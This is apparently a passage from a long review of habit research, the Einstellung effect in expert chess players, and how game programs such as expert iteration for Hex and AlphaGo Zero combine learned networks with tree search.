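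A further, practical problem is that earlier studies found no correlation between how much people relied on model-free learning in a standard laboratory task and other measures of their habits, as Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*.

One remedy is to count repetitions instead of averaging rewards. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people press keys in response to targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each press. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions that participants hadn't been told about. On about 15% of trials, two targets appeared at once, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. The next step of the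 sequence was sometimes the better target and sometimes the worse one.

The researchers measured the habit for each key as the share of past occasions on which the person had pressed it after the same two preceding presses. (They used the cached-value rule for the goal-directed side of their model, so the field does not use these terms consistently.) Models in which habit strength depended on repetition explained people's choices better than models in which it stayed constant. Under this measure, longer practice makes a habit harder to undo. After 100 presses of one key, a person needs more than 100 presses of another to give it the larger share, and after 10,000 they need more than 10,000.

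However, participants relied on the habit when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one, even with little more than half a second to respond.

### Habits that appear only under time pressure

If people can suppress habits this well, experimenters may miss habits that exist. For years researchers trained people to press certain keys, changed the rules, and found that people adapted easily no matter how long they had practised. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) suspected that participants were still preparing the old response and replacing it before they moved.

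Frölich and colleagues taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols from the Phoenician alphabet. In one condition, people practised for 4,000 trials over four days. In the other, the same people learned a different set of symbols and practised only until they had answered correctly five times in a row for each symbol, which took about 40 trials by the researchers' account. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the four symbols.

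With no time limit, long practice did not seem to make the new rule harder to learn. People took 44 trials on average to master it after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hardwick and colleagues then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone.

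People who had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond could only guess. With between 300 and 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after an informed response became possible, they made this error 25 percentage points more often than they did after minimal practice. The gap shrank to 7 points over the next 300 milliseconds, but a small excess of old responses remained even when people had 900 milliseconds or more.

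Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the old and new responses start forming at the same time, but the old one is ready first. The new one replaces it when ready, and the person makes whichever response is prepared at the moment they have to move. If the old response takes 350 milliseconds to prepare and the new one takes 500, a person who has to press a key at 400 milliseconds will press the old one, but at 600 they will press the new one. Both processes start together, as in Sloman's parallel model of reasoning, but the result looks like a default answer followed by a correction.

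In a second experiment, another 14 people trained for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. When they had to answer quickly, they pressed the old key about 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group. They also needed 76 trials to master the new rule, apparently because they kept responding at the speed they were used to. But on each trial, they needed about as much time to produce the new response as the four-day group did. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that the extra practice made the old response available sooner, which left a longer interval in which people could give it by mistake, and that this explains the results without assuming a stronger habit.

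Imposing a deadline is somewhat artificial, and Oh and Collins (2025) did not use one in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*. Their participants used key presses to guide a figure through a small maze, with either 200 or 600 training trials. They then learned a second set of rules, with two of the keys swapped. In the final test, the two sets of rules alternated unpredictably, and people could press as often as they liked for three seconds on each trial. In the main version of the experiment, people with 600 training trials made more errors that matched the old rules than people with 200 did during roughly the first second and a half. By the last second, the difference had largely disappeared because people had corrected themselves.

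### Different tests of habit disagree

Response remapping, which swaps the correct responses, is the newer of the two main tests. The classic one is outcome devaluation, which comes from research on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter makes the food unappealing, for instance by poisoning it. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, it is acting out of habit rather than to get the food.

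In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues reported that, with longer training, people keep responding for a reward they no longer want. Participants pressed keys to earn snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it, and then could press again. Those with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had tired of, while those with three days of training kept pressing. Wood and colleagues cite the study as evidence that habits are insensitive to rewards, but three later teams could not reproduce the effect of longer training.

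Two of those teams noticed that many people kept pressing after only one day of training, and suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that extra training adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that some participants still wanted the food, perhaps because they planned to eat it later or had stopped eating before they were full.

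To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two rewards count as a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day, and most people in both groups adjusted to the change. Those who kept pressing tended to have misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, they again found that people were more likely to keep pressing if the devaluation had not worked on them, so it is doubtful that the task had detected habits.

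Devaluation tests could still have been failing because they give people too much time. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* Two groups, of 29 and 28 people, completed identical training of 1,440 trials over six days. They learned whether to telephone or cycle to each of four organisations on behalf of a character called Sam, who was rewarded with either company or time in nature. On the seventh day, one group was told that Sam had grown bored with one of these rewards and that they should stop responding to the two organisations that provided it. The other group was told that two organisations now wanted the opposite response. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

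As expected, people in the remapping group gave the old response most often when they had less than half a second, and about 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds. People in the devaluation group responded to the unwanted organisations slightly more often when they had more time, largely because two participants seemed to be doing the opposite of what they had been told.

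Part of the reason is that people in a hurry often did nothing. With less than half a second, the devaluation group failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials that required a response, so a general reluctance to press would have hidden any habit. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index that is 0 when someone adapts perfectly to the change and 1 when they don't adapt at all. Both groups became less habitual with more time, but the index fell from 0.50 to 0.10 in the remapping group and only from 0.38 to 0.32 in the devaluation group.

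The comparison is limited because the researchers did not assign people to the two tests at random. Without a group that had little training, they also could not tell how many of the fast errors were due to practice. People's accuracy when asked which organisation provided which reward fell from 93% at the start to 79% a week later. The researchers refreshed everyone's memory before the test, but some people may still have gone on responding because they were unsure of the outcome.

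The two tests also differ in that people must withhold a response in one and choose a different response in the other. This difference may matter more than whether a reward has lost its value. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, devalued a reward in a task where the best reply was to press another key. Over three days, their participants saw some pictures 3.5 times as often as others. Switching to another response reduced their speed and accuracy more for the heavily practised pictures than for the less practised ones. Some of the extra slowing may be an artefact, since the researchers measured it against people's speed in training, which was already higher for the practised pictures. Even so, devaluation can apparently reveal an effect of practice when people have to replace a response instead of withholding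 it.

Choosing a move in a game is closer to replacing a response, since a player who rejects the familiar move usually has to find another. But in all these experiments, somebody told the participants that the old response was now wrong, and players seldom get such a warning during a game. A player affected by the Einstellung effect has time to reconsider but never finds the better move because the familiar one looks good enough.

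## Do expert players get stuck on familiar moves?

Experienced chess players often see a good move within seconds, because the position reminds them of others they have played or studied. These memories can also stop them from finding a better move. This happens even to masters, although the strongest players are the least affected.

### How players store patterns

Strong players can look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it from memory much more accurately than beginners can. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that players remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A castled king with its rook and three pawns, for example, may be a single chunk to an experienced player and five separate pieces to a beginner. Players acquire chunks over thousands of hours, and recognising one can remind them of moves and plans that go with it.

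Fernand Gobet and Simon added in their 1996 template theory that common chunks grow into larger structures called templates. Each has a fixed core and slots for details that vary from game to game. Players can store new information in a template in about a quarter of a second, according to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023).

Chassy and colleagues tested how much players understand at a glance. They showed 56 positions, for five seconds each, to 63 players ranging from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. After each position, the players judged which side was ahead and by how much. Differences in playing strength accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. Players did worse when the board had more pieces, which fits the idea that they build their understanding chunk by chunk.

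Patterns also guide where players look. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, made two versions of each of eight chess problems by changing one bishop into a knight, which put the best move in a different part of the board. Experts favoured the relevant part within their first five fixations (the pauses between eye movements), while novices did so only later. This guidance helps when the pattern a player recognises leads to the best move.

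### A familiar method can hide a simpler one

The Einstellung effect takes its name from a German word for a mental set or attitude. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out water with three jugs. If the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the first jug once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

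Luchins gave people five problems that this method solved, followed by two that also had a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but filling the first jug and pouring off 3 is easier. Over 80% of people used the long method. He then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, such as measuring 25 with jugs of 28, 76 and 3. This time 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five problems.

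Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of Experts* that solving five problems doesn't make anyone an expert, so the jug problems show little about people with years of practice. In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 chess players four problems that they could solve with a smothered mate, a well-known way to checkmate a king that its own pieces have boxed in. In the next problem the smothered mate still worked, but there were also two shorter solutions, and ten of the players missed both. Half of them then practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they saw the problem again, each group found the solution it had practised and missed the other.

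In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Only 11% of their answers were the better solution. Six players of similar strength got the same problems with one piece moved to rule out the familiar solution, and they found the better one 69% of the time.

Saariluoma's results had several weaknesses. He told players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking for a second one. Most of the players were also fairly weak, and he never checked whether those who missed a short solution could find it once the familiar one was gone.

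### Masters who missed a mate in three

Bilalić and colleagues designed their experiment to fix these problems. They showed chess experts a position in which White could force a smothered mate in five moves, giving check with every move and sacrificing the queen to make a black rook block its own king's escape. The position also had a less familiar mate in three. It starts with the same queen check, but the second move is a quiet one that threatens mate on two different squares, and Black can't defend both.

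The experts had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest way to win. All of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The researchers showed those who didn't find the mate in three a second position, in which a black bishop had been moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the mate in three did. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

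| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the mate in three with both mates available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

The second position shows that the experts could find the mate in three. Comparing them with weaker players gives an estimate of how much the familiar mate lowered their performance. With both mates available, International Masters (five standard deviations above the average player) did about as well as Class A players (two above) did without the familiar one. Masters (four above) did about as well as Class B players (one above), and Candidate Masters (three above) did no better than average players. The gap in skill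 is three standard deviations in each case.

On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a standard deviation is about 200 points, so the cost is about 600 points. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)) ≈ 0.03

or about three points from 100 games.

This estimate is rough. Each of the weaker classes had only eight players, so the 13% for Class B was one person. The identical scores of Candidate Masters and average players also mean little, because both were zero and the problem may have been far too hard for either group.

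A second experiment with four other problems is more convincing. Bilalić and colleagues asked players for the best move, as in a real game, and gave them five minutes per problem. With the familiar solution present, International Masters and Grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Players three standard deviations weaker than each group, who saw versions without the familiar solution, scored 91%, 66% and 47% respectively. The estimate therefore holds up on problems where nobody scored zero, and the Candidate Masters did somewhat worse than average players.

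Experts did not expect an effect of this size. Twelve of them looked at both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. One said the study would need a harder problem.

### Looking for another move without looking away

The players who missed the mate in three said they had searched for a shorter solution. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a 2010 review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a further experiment that recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. None of those who saw the position with both mates found the shorter one. They believed they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces of the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the mate in three.

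The players who saw only the position without the smothered mate all found the shorter solution. At first they looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then began to concentrate on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the answer.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a player's first idea directs attention towards whatever supports it. The player keeps noticing features of the position that fit the smothered mate, becomes more convinced that it is the right solution, and never examines the squares that would suggest something else. In De Neys's model of reasoning, people deliberate when two intuitions compete, but here the second intuition may never arise.

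The familiar solution also kept distracting players after it no longer worked. Experts who had already seen the first position took an average of 78 seconds to find the mate in three in the second position. Experts of similar strength who had not seen the first position took 37 seconds, although the board was new to them.

### Stronger players are less affected

Expertise does not necessarily make people inflexible. All six Grandmasters found the mate in three, and they didn't need to search for longer. They took a median of 7 seconds to find it, while the players who failed gave up after 8 or 9. Knowing less did not help either. When Bilalić and colleagues showed the first position to some players weaker than Candidate Masters, all of them missed the shorter mate.

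In the second experiment, stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately. On average, International Masters and Grandmasters did so half the time and Candidate Masters 9% of the time. Stronger players were also more likely to find the move later if they missed it at first. On the three problems where anyone saw the best move immediately, International Masters and Grandmasters later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had missed it, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

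Logan's theory of automaticity, in which the first stored memory to be retrieved determines the answer, partly explains this. Stronger players have seen the rarer solution more often than weaker players, so they have more memories of it. But they have presumably seen the familiar solution even more often, so a memory of that one should nearly always be retrieved first. Bilalić and colleagues think template theory is a better explanation, because it allows small details of a position to bring a rare move to mind directly.

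Their third experiment used positions from a line of play in which all 12 participants specialised. In the first position, a standard plan was correct. In the second, one piece stood on a different square and the plan failed. In the third, that piece was still on the new square, but other changes made the plan work again. Everyone solved the first two positions. In the third, four of the five Grandmasters saw that the plan worked, and none of the other seven players did. Most players thought of the plan but dismissed it. They had learned that a piece on that square ruled the plan out, and they kept applying this rule when it no longer held.

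### When the familiar move is a mistake

The smothered mate was a winning solution, so the position gave players no reason to keep looking. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. They recorded the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 club players without official ratings. Each of four problems contained a move that resembled a well-known checkmate but did not lead to mate.

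In one problem, the familiar move was good, though not the best. Eight experts and eight novices chose it, and they kept looking at the area of the board around it throughout. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from that area. In the other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts and few of the novices chose it, and both groups gradually turned their attention elsewhere.

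Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback that the familiar idea doesn't work, so they look for another. This is plausible, but only one problem had a good familiar move, and that position may have differed from the others in ways that also mattered.

Feedback helps only if the player notices it. In one problem from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move, their lowest score on the four problems. Experts seem able to abandon a familiar move when they can see what is wrong with it, but the move may still look good to them if the refutation is hard to find.

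In eye-tracking studies, total looking time alone can make players seem more stuck on a familiar move than they are. Sheridan and Reingold found that experts who chose the best move often glanced back at the area of the familiar move, apparently to work out how their own move would affect the pieces there. Players who chose the familiar move looked there less often but for longer at a time, which is better evidence that they were stuck.

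### When the rules change

Another way to look for inflexibility is to change the game. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under modified rules. Experts had more trouble than novices with deep changes to the game's structure, while novices had more trouble with changes to how it looked. The experts still played better than the novices, but by a smaller margin than before.

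Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with different rules is a new game, in which the bridge players were no longer experts. They make the same objection to a 1995 study in which waitresses and bartenders did worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, since serving drinks is a different skill from judging angles. A better-controlled 1997 study found that people with experience of handling liquids did better at the task.

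The objection is right that these studies don't show that experts overlook good moves in the game they know. The bridge players struggled because they carried old habits into a new game, much like people who had practised pressing one key and then had to press another. The chess experiments are stronger evidence that experts overlook good moves in a familiar game, because the rules stayed the same and the players had the knowledge they needed.

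### Does more thinking time help?

In 2012, Moxley, Ericsson and two colleagues studied whether experts improve on their first idea by thinking longer, which matters if that idea can hide a better one. They gave players at two skill levels up to five minutes per position and compared the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. The stronger players had better first ideas, but in complex positions both groups tended to improve on theirs.

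Chassy and colleagues doubt that the first move players mentioned was purely intuitive. Players usually spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings in a new position before they propose a move, so they may already have deliberated. Chassy and colleagues also note that the quality of the first move accounted for only 7.8% of the differences in skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%.

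Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, asked for the first answer much sooner. They gave 34 players two tactical positions, which called for precise calculation, and two strategic positions, which called for long-term planning. Players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and another four minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, had agreed on a score for each possible move, from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best.

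The average score rose from 3.05 after 15 seconds to 3.36 at the end. The improvement came from the two weaker groups, whose ratings averaged 1,659 and 2,227. The ten masters, who averaged 2,506, did no better with the extra time, and the first move they thought of was usually better than their second or third.

The authors take this as a reason for masters to trust their first idea. But the difference in gains between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), and a sample of ten masters and four positions is too small to rule out a modest benefit. All the players had also written down a move before they started to calculate, which may have made them less willing to change it.

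Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment online with 92 weaker players (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*). They found no clear evidence that the first move these players thought of was better than the later ones, and concluded that taking the first option is reliable only at a high level of skill.

They also state that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones, but their averages suggest otherwise. On the same five-point scale, the average rose from 2.32 after 15 seconds to 2.93 after the extra time. In the tactical positions it rose from 2.22 to 3.11, and in the strategic ones from 2.41 to 2.75. Thinking longer seems to have helped players at this level, particularly when there was something definite to calculate.

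Data from real games seem at first to contradict the idea that experts get stuck on familiar moves. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) compared the time professionals spent on each move with the move's quality. Silicon Canals reports that the study covered more than 215,000 moves by players rated at least 2,500 and left out each player's first 15 moves because these often come from memory. Quick moves were more likely than slow ones to match the first choice of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. This held after the researchers controlled for several measures of the position's difficulty.

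However, players with more time available made better moves overall. The likely explanation is that players choose when to stop thinking. If they quickly find a strong move and it passes a brief check, they play it. If they find no convincing move, they keep searching and may still play a poor one. Long thinking then indicates a hard decision, and rushing the player would not improve the move.

Two other studies that Silicon Canals describes support this reading. In one, 20 grandmasters blundered more often when they were seriously short of time. In the other, based on about 200 million online moves, extra time improved play, and masters sometimes gained more from it than less experienced players did. This suggests that even the best players benefit from deliberation.

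## How do board-game programs combine learned intuition with search?

A strong human player sees promising moves at once and then calculates where they lead. Over years of study, this calculation also improves the player's first impressions. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) designed a program to learn the same way. They took the idea from dual-process theory, comparing the program's neural network to System 1 and its tree search to System 2.

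In standard reinforcement learning, the network must both find good plans and store them, with no slower process to supply better moves. In expert iteration, a method from Anthony and colleagues, search finds the plans and the network learns to apply them to other positions.

They tested the method on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White the left and right edges. Computers can simulate Hex games quickly, but like Go, the game has many possible moves and needs long-term strategy.

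### Searching by simulated games

The slow component of the Hex program is Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out thousands of simulated games. Older chess programs used minimax, which assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, and tried to check every move to a certain depth. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls how strange Monte Carlo tree search seemed to researchers in 2006. It sampled moves at random and skipped some by design, yet it played Go much better than minimax did.

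Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its search tree, always taking the one with the highest score.
2. When it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. It plays random moves for both sides until the game ends. This is called a rollout.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move it followed in the tree.

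The score in the first step is usually

r/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r is the number of those simulations that it won, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is larger for moves that the search has tried less often.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, winning 48 of 80 simulations with move A and 11 of 20 with move B. With c = 0.25, the value Anthony and colleagues used in their plain search, A scores 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66 and B scores 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67. The search tries B next despite its lower win rate, because 20 simulations are weak evidence.

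The program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's moves, from the opponent's point of view. As simulations accumulate, they concentrate on the strongest replies, so a move with one good refutation ends up with a poor average. After 10,000 simulations, the Hex program plays the move it has tried most often.

Anthony and colleagues also use a shortcut called RAVE. A cell worth taking later in a Hex game is often worth taking now, so each simulation also provides rough evidence about whether to play its later moves now. As the search gathers direct results, it gives this evidence less weight: 71% after 1,000 visits to a position and 30% after 10,000.

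### The training loop

Anthony and colleagues call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The two improve each other in a loop:

1. The network plays games against itself, which supplies positions to study.
2. The search analyses each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new network learns to reproduce those records.
4. The new network guides the next search, and the loop starts again.

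Ordinary imitation learning tends to stall once the apprentice is as good as the expert. In this loop the expert also improves, because it uses the apprentice's knowledge. The network can learn from the search only when the search finds better moves than the network would choose itself. How fast the program improves depends on the size of that advantage and how much of it the next network learns.

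The search is far slower than the network, so the program spends most of its training time producing moves for the network to imitate. Anthony and colleagues found that the program learned considerably faster when they kept moves from earlier rounds instead of starting a new collection each round.

They also compared expert iteration with a method that learns from game results alone, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, and its five training runs varied little. They think this is because a network trained on results can adapt too closely to its current opponent, whereas a search considers several possible replies to each move.

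### Why the network learns from visit counts

The simplest way to imitate a search is to copy the move it chose. If a* is that move, the network's penalty for a position s is

−ln π(a* | s)

which is small when the network gives the chosen move a high probability. Anthony and colleagues instead trained their network to match the share of simulations that the search gave to each move:

−Σ (n(s,a)/n(s)) ln π(a | s)

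Here n(s,a) is the number of times the search tried move a, n(s) is the total number of simulations, and the sum covers all the moves.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.1 and move B a probability of 0.9 in two different positions. In the first, the search tries A 5,200 times and B 4,800 times. In the second, it tries A 9,800 times and B 200 times. Training on the chosen move, A, gives a penalty of 2.30 in both positions. Training on visit counts gives a penalty of 1.25 in the first, where the two moves are about equally good, and 2.26 in the second, where B is probably a serious mistake. The network therefore learns to be most accurate in positions where a wrong move does the most harm.

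Anthony and colleagues trained one network in each way on 100,000 positions. The networks' accuracy at predicting the search's choice differed by no more than one percentage point. But the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which means it would score about 57% against the other. It presumably made mistakes about as often, but less serious ones. Visit counts also help in the loop because the next search needs an estimate of how promising every move is, including those the last search rejected.

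The researchers then let the network choose moves in practice games and had the search analyse the resulting positions, because a network's own mistakes lead to positions that a stronger player would rarely reach. Another 300,000 positions collected this way added 120 Elo points. Without looking ahead, the network then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search used to train it.

### How the network guides the search

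To use the network in the search, Anthony and colleagues add a bonus to each move's score:

w·π(a | s)/(n + 1)

where π(a | s) is the move's prior, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and w controls how much influence the network has. The best value they found for w was 100, close to the average number of simulations per move in the current position.

| Times the search has tried the move | Bonus with a prior of 0.5 | Bonus with a prior of 0.05 |
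|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 999 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at first the bonus almost entirely determines which move the search tries. The search tries each move in the current position at least once and then returns to the one with a prior of 0.5. It tries that move about 19 times before trying the move with a prior of 0.05 a second time. By 999 visits, the favoured move's bonus is only 0.05, and the search can switch to a move with a clearly better win rate.

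Chess players affected by the Einstellung effect keep returning to their first idea. In the Hex program, the bonus for an initially favored move shrinks each time the search returns to it, but a good move with a very low prior may still get few visits.

The guided search won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Using the network halved the search speed, so a fairer comparison gives plain search twice as many simulations. But with twice as many simulations, plain search won only 56% of games against its original version. The network added about 600 Elo points, while doubling the simulations added about 40.

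This comparison excludes the computation used in training. The network had learned from 400,000 positions, most of them analysed with 10,000 simulations each. That computation is worthwhile only if the program then uses the network many times.

### The final Hex program

The final program also had a value estimate, so the search did not have to look as far ahead. Training a value estimate takes results from more than 100,000 separate games, and playing that many with full searches would have taken too much computation. Anthony and colleagues instead trained it on games that the network played without search, and combined its estimates with those from rollouts.

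Adding the value estimate made the search much stronger, and the networks that learned from it soon improved too. Later in training, the network alone easily beat the full search from earlier rounds.

The opponent was MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. The new program started with only the rules, while MoHex relies on knowledge its programmers built in, including a procedure for proving that some moves are not worth considering.

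| MoHex's search | Games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move, the same as its opponent | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds per move, with an extra endgame solver | 55.6% |

MoHex was faster per simulation, so ten times as many simulations took it a little over six times as long as its opponent.

These results are good but don't show that the program was the best at Hex. All the games were on a 9×9 board, and tournaments usually use 11×11 or 13×13. MoHex 2.0 already existed and was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it. Their 75.3% score corresponds to a lead of only about 190 points. They say they cannot tell whether their program is better than its strongest rival.

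### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for Go. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver and colleagues had submitted their paper before Anthony and colleagues published the first version of theirs.

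Silver and colleagues explain the loop through policy iteration, a classic algorithm from the 1960s, rather than psychology. Policy iteration alternates between estimating how well a policy performs and using those estimates to choose better actions. In AlphaGo Zero, the search helps with both steps. It usually picks better moves than the network would alone, and the results of games played with it show who tends to win from each position.

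One network produces both the policy p and the value estimate v. Training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, π is the search's visit counts turned into probabilities, and θ is the set of numbers that make up the network. The first term penalises bad predictions of the result, and the second penalises differences from the search's choices. The third discourages very large numbers in the network, which helps to prevent it from memorising its training games.

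*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that each move's search provides a training target as soon as it finishes. The result z is available only at the end of the game.

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo Zero follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n)

where Q is the average value estimate of the positions that the search has reached through the move, P is the prior, N is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c controls how widely the search explores.

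Here is an invented example with c = 1 after 400 visits, so that √N = 20.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.10 | 99 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The search tries B next, because B's results have been better than those of A, the move the network rated highest. If the search didn't try C again until the position had 1,600 visits, √N would be 40 and C's bonus would double to 0.20, so C would eventually get another try. AlphaGo Zero's formula uses one term both to favour the moves the network rates highly and to make the search return to neglected ones. The Hex formula uses a separate term for the second purpose, and its network bonus can only shrink.

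This makes the prior more important, because a move with a prior of zero never gets a bonus. During training, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors of the moves in the current position, using three parts network to one part noise. If the network gives a move a probability of zero but the noise gives it 0.1, its prior becomes 0.025. The search can then try the move and drop it if it is bad.

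The table lists the other main differences between the two programs.

| | Hex program | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 9×9 | 19×19 |
| First teacher | Plain tree search | Search guided by an untrained network |
| Simulations per move | 10,000 | 1,600 in training |
| Positions used for training | One from each game | All positions from recent games |
| Judging a new position | Rollouts and value estimate | Value estimate only |
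| Value estimate learns from | Games without search | Games with search |
| Layers in the network's main part | 13 | 39 or 79 |
| When a new network takes over | Always | If it wins more than 55% of 400 test games |

The test games guard against replacing a good network with a worse one. A new network of equal strength would pass by luck only about one time in 50. Anthony and colleagues skipped such a test because it would have taken too long compared with their training. They estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their program.

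Google DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher". After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network from the three-day run (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. In this case, learning to imitate a search that kept improving produced a stronger player than learning to imitate people.

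AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its network design as well as the loop. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same set of games, switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points. Producing the policy and value estimate with one network instead of two added about 600 more.

### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues rated several programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. One was AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search, always choosing the move with the highest prior probability.

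| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning. By the usual Elo formula, a 2,130-point gap means the network without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the network with search. That figure is an extrapolation, since no one plays that many games, but the advantage is clearly very large.

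The network was still strong on its own, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

The 2,130 points measure what search adds during a game to a network that has already learned from search. They understate search's overall contribution because they leave out what the network gained by imitating it. Designers can also build networks that play strongly without a separate search, so the 2,130 points don't show that a program needs one to play well.

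### From Go to other games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, learned each game from its rules alone. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then the strongest specialised chess program.

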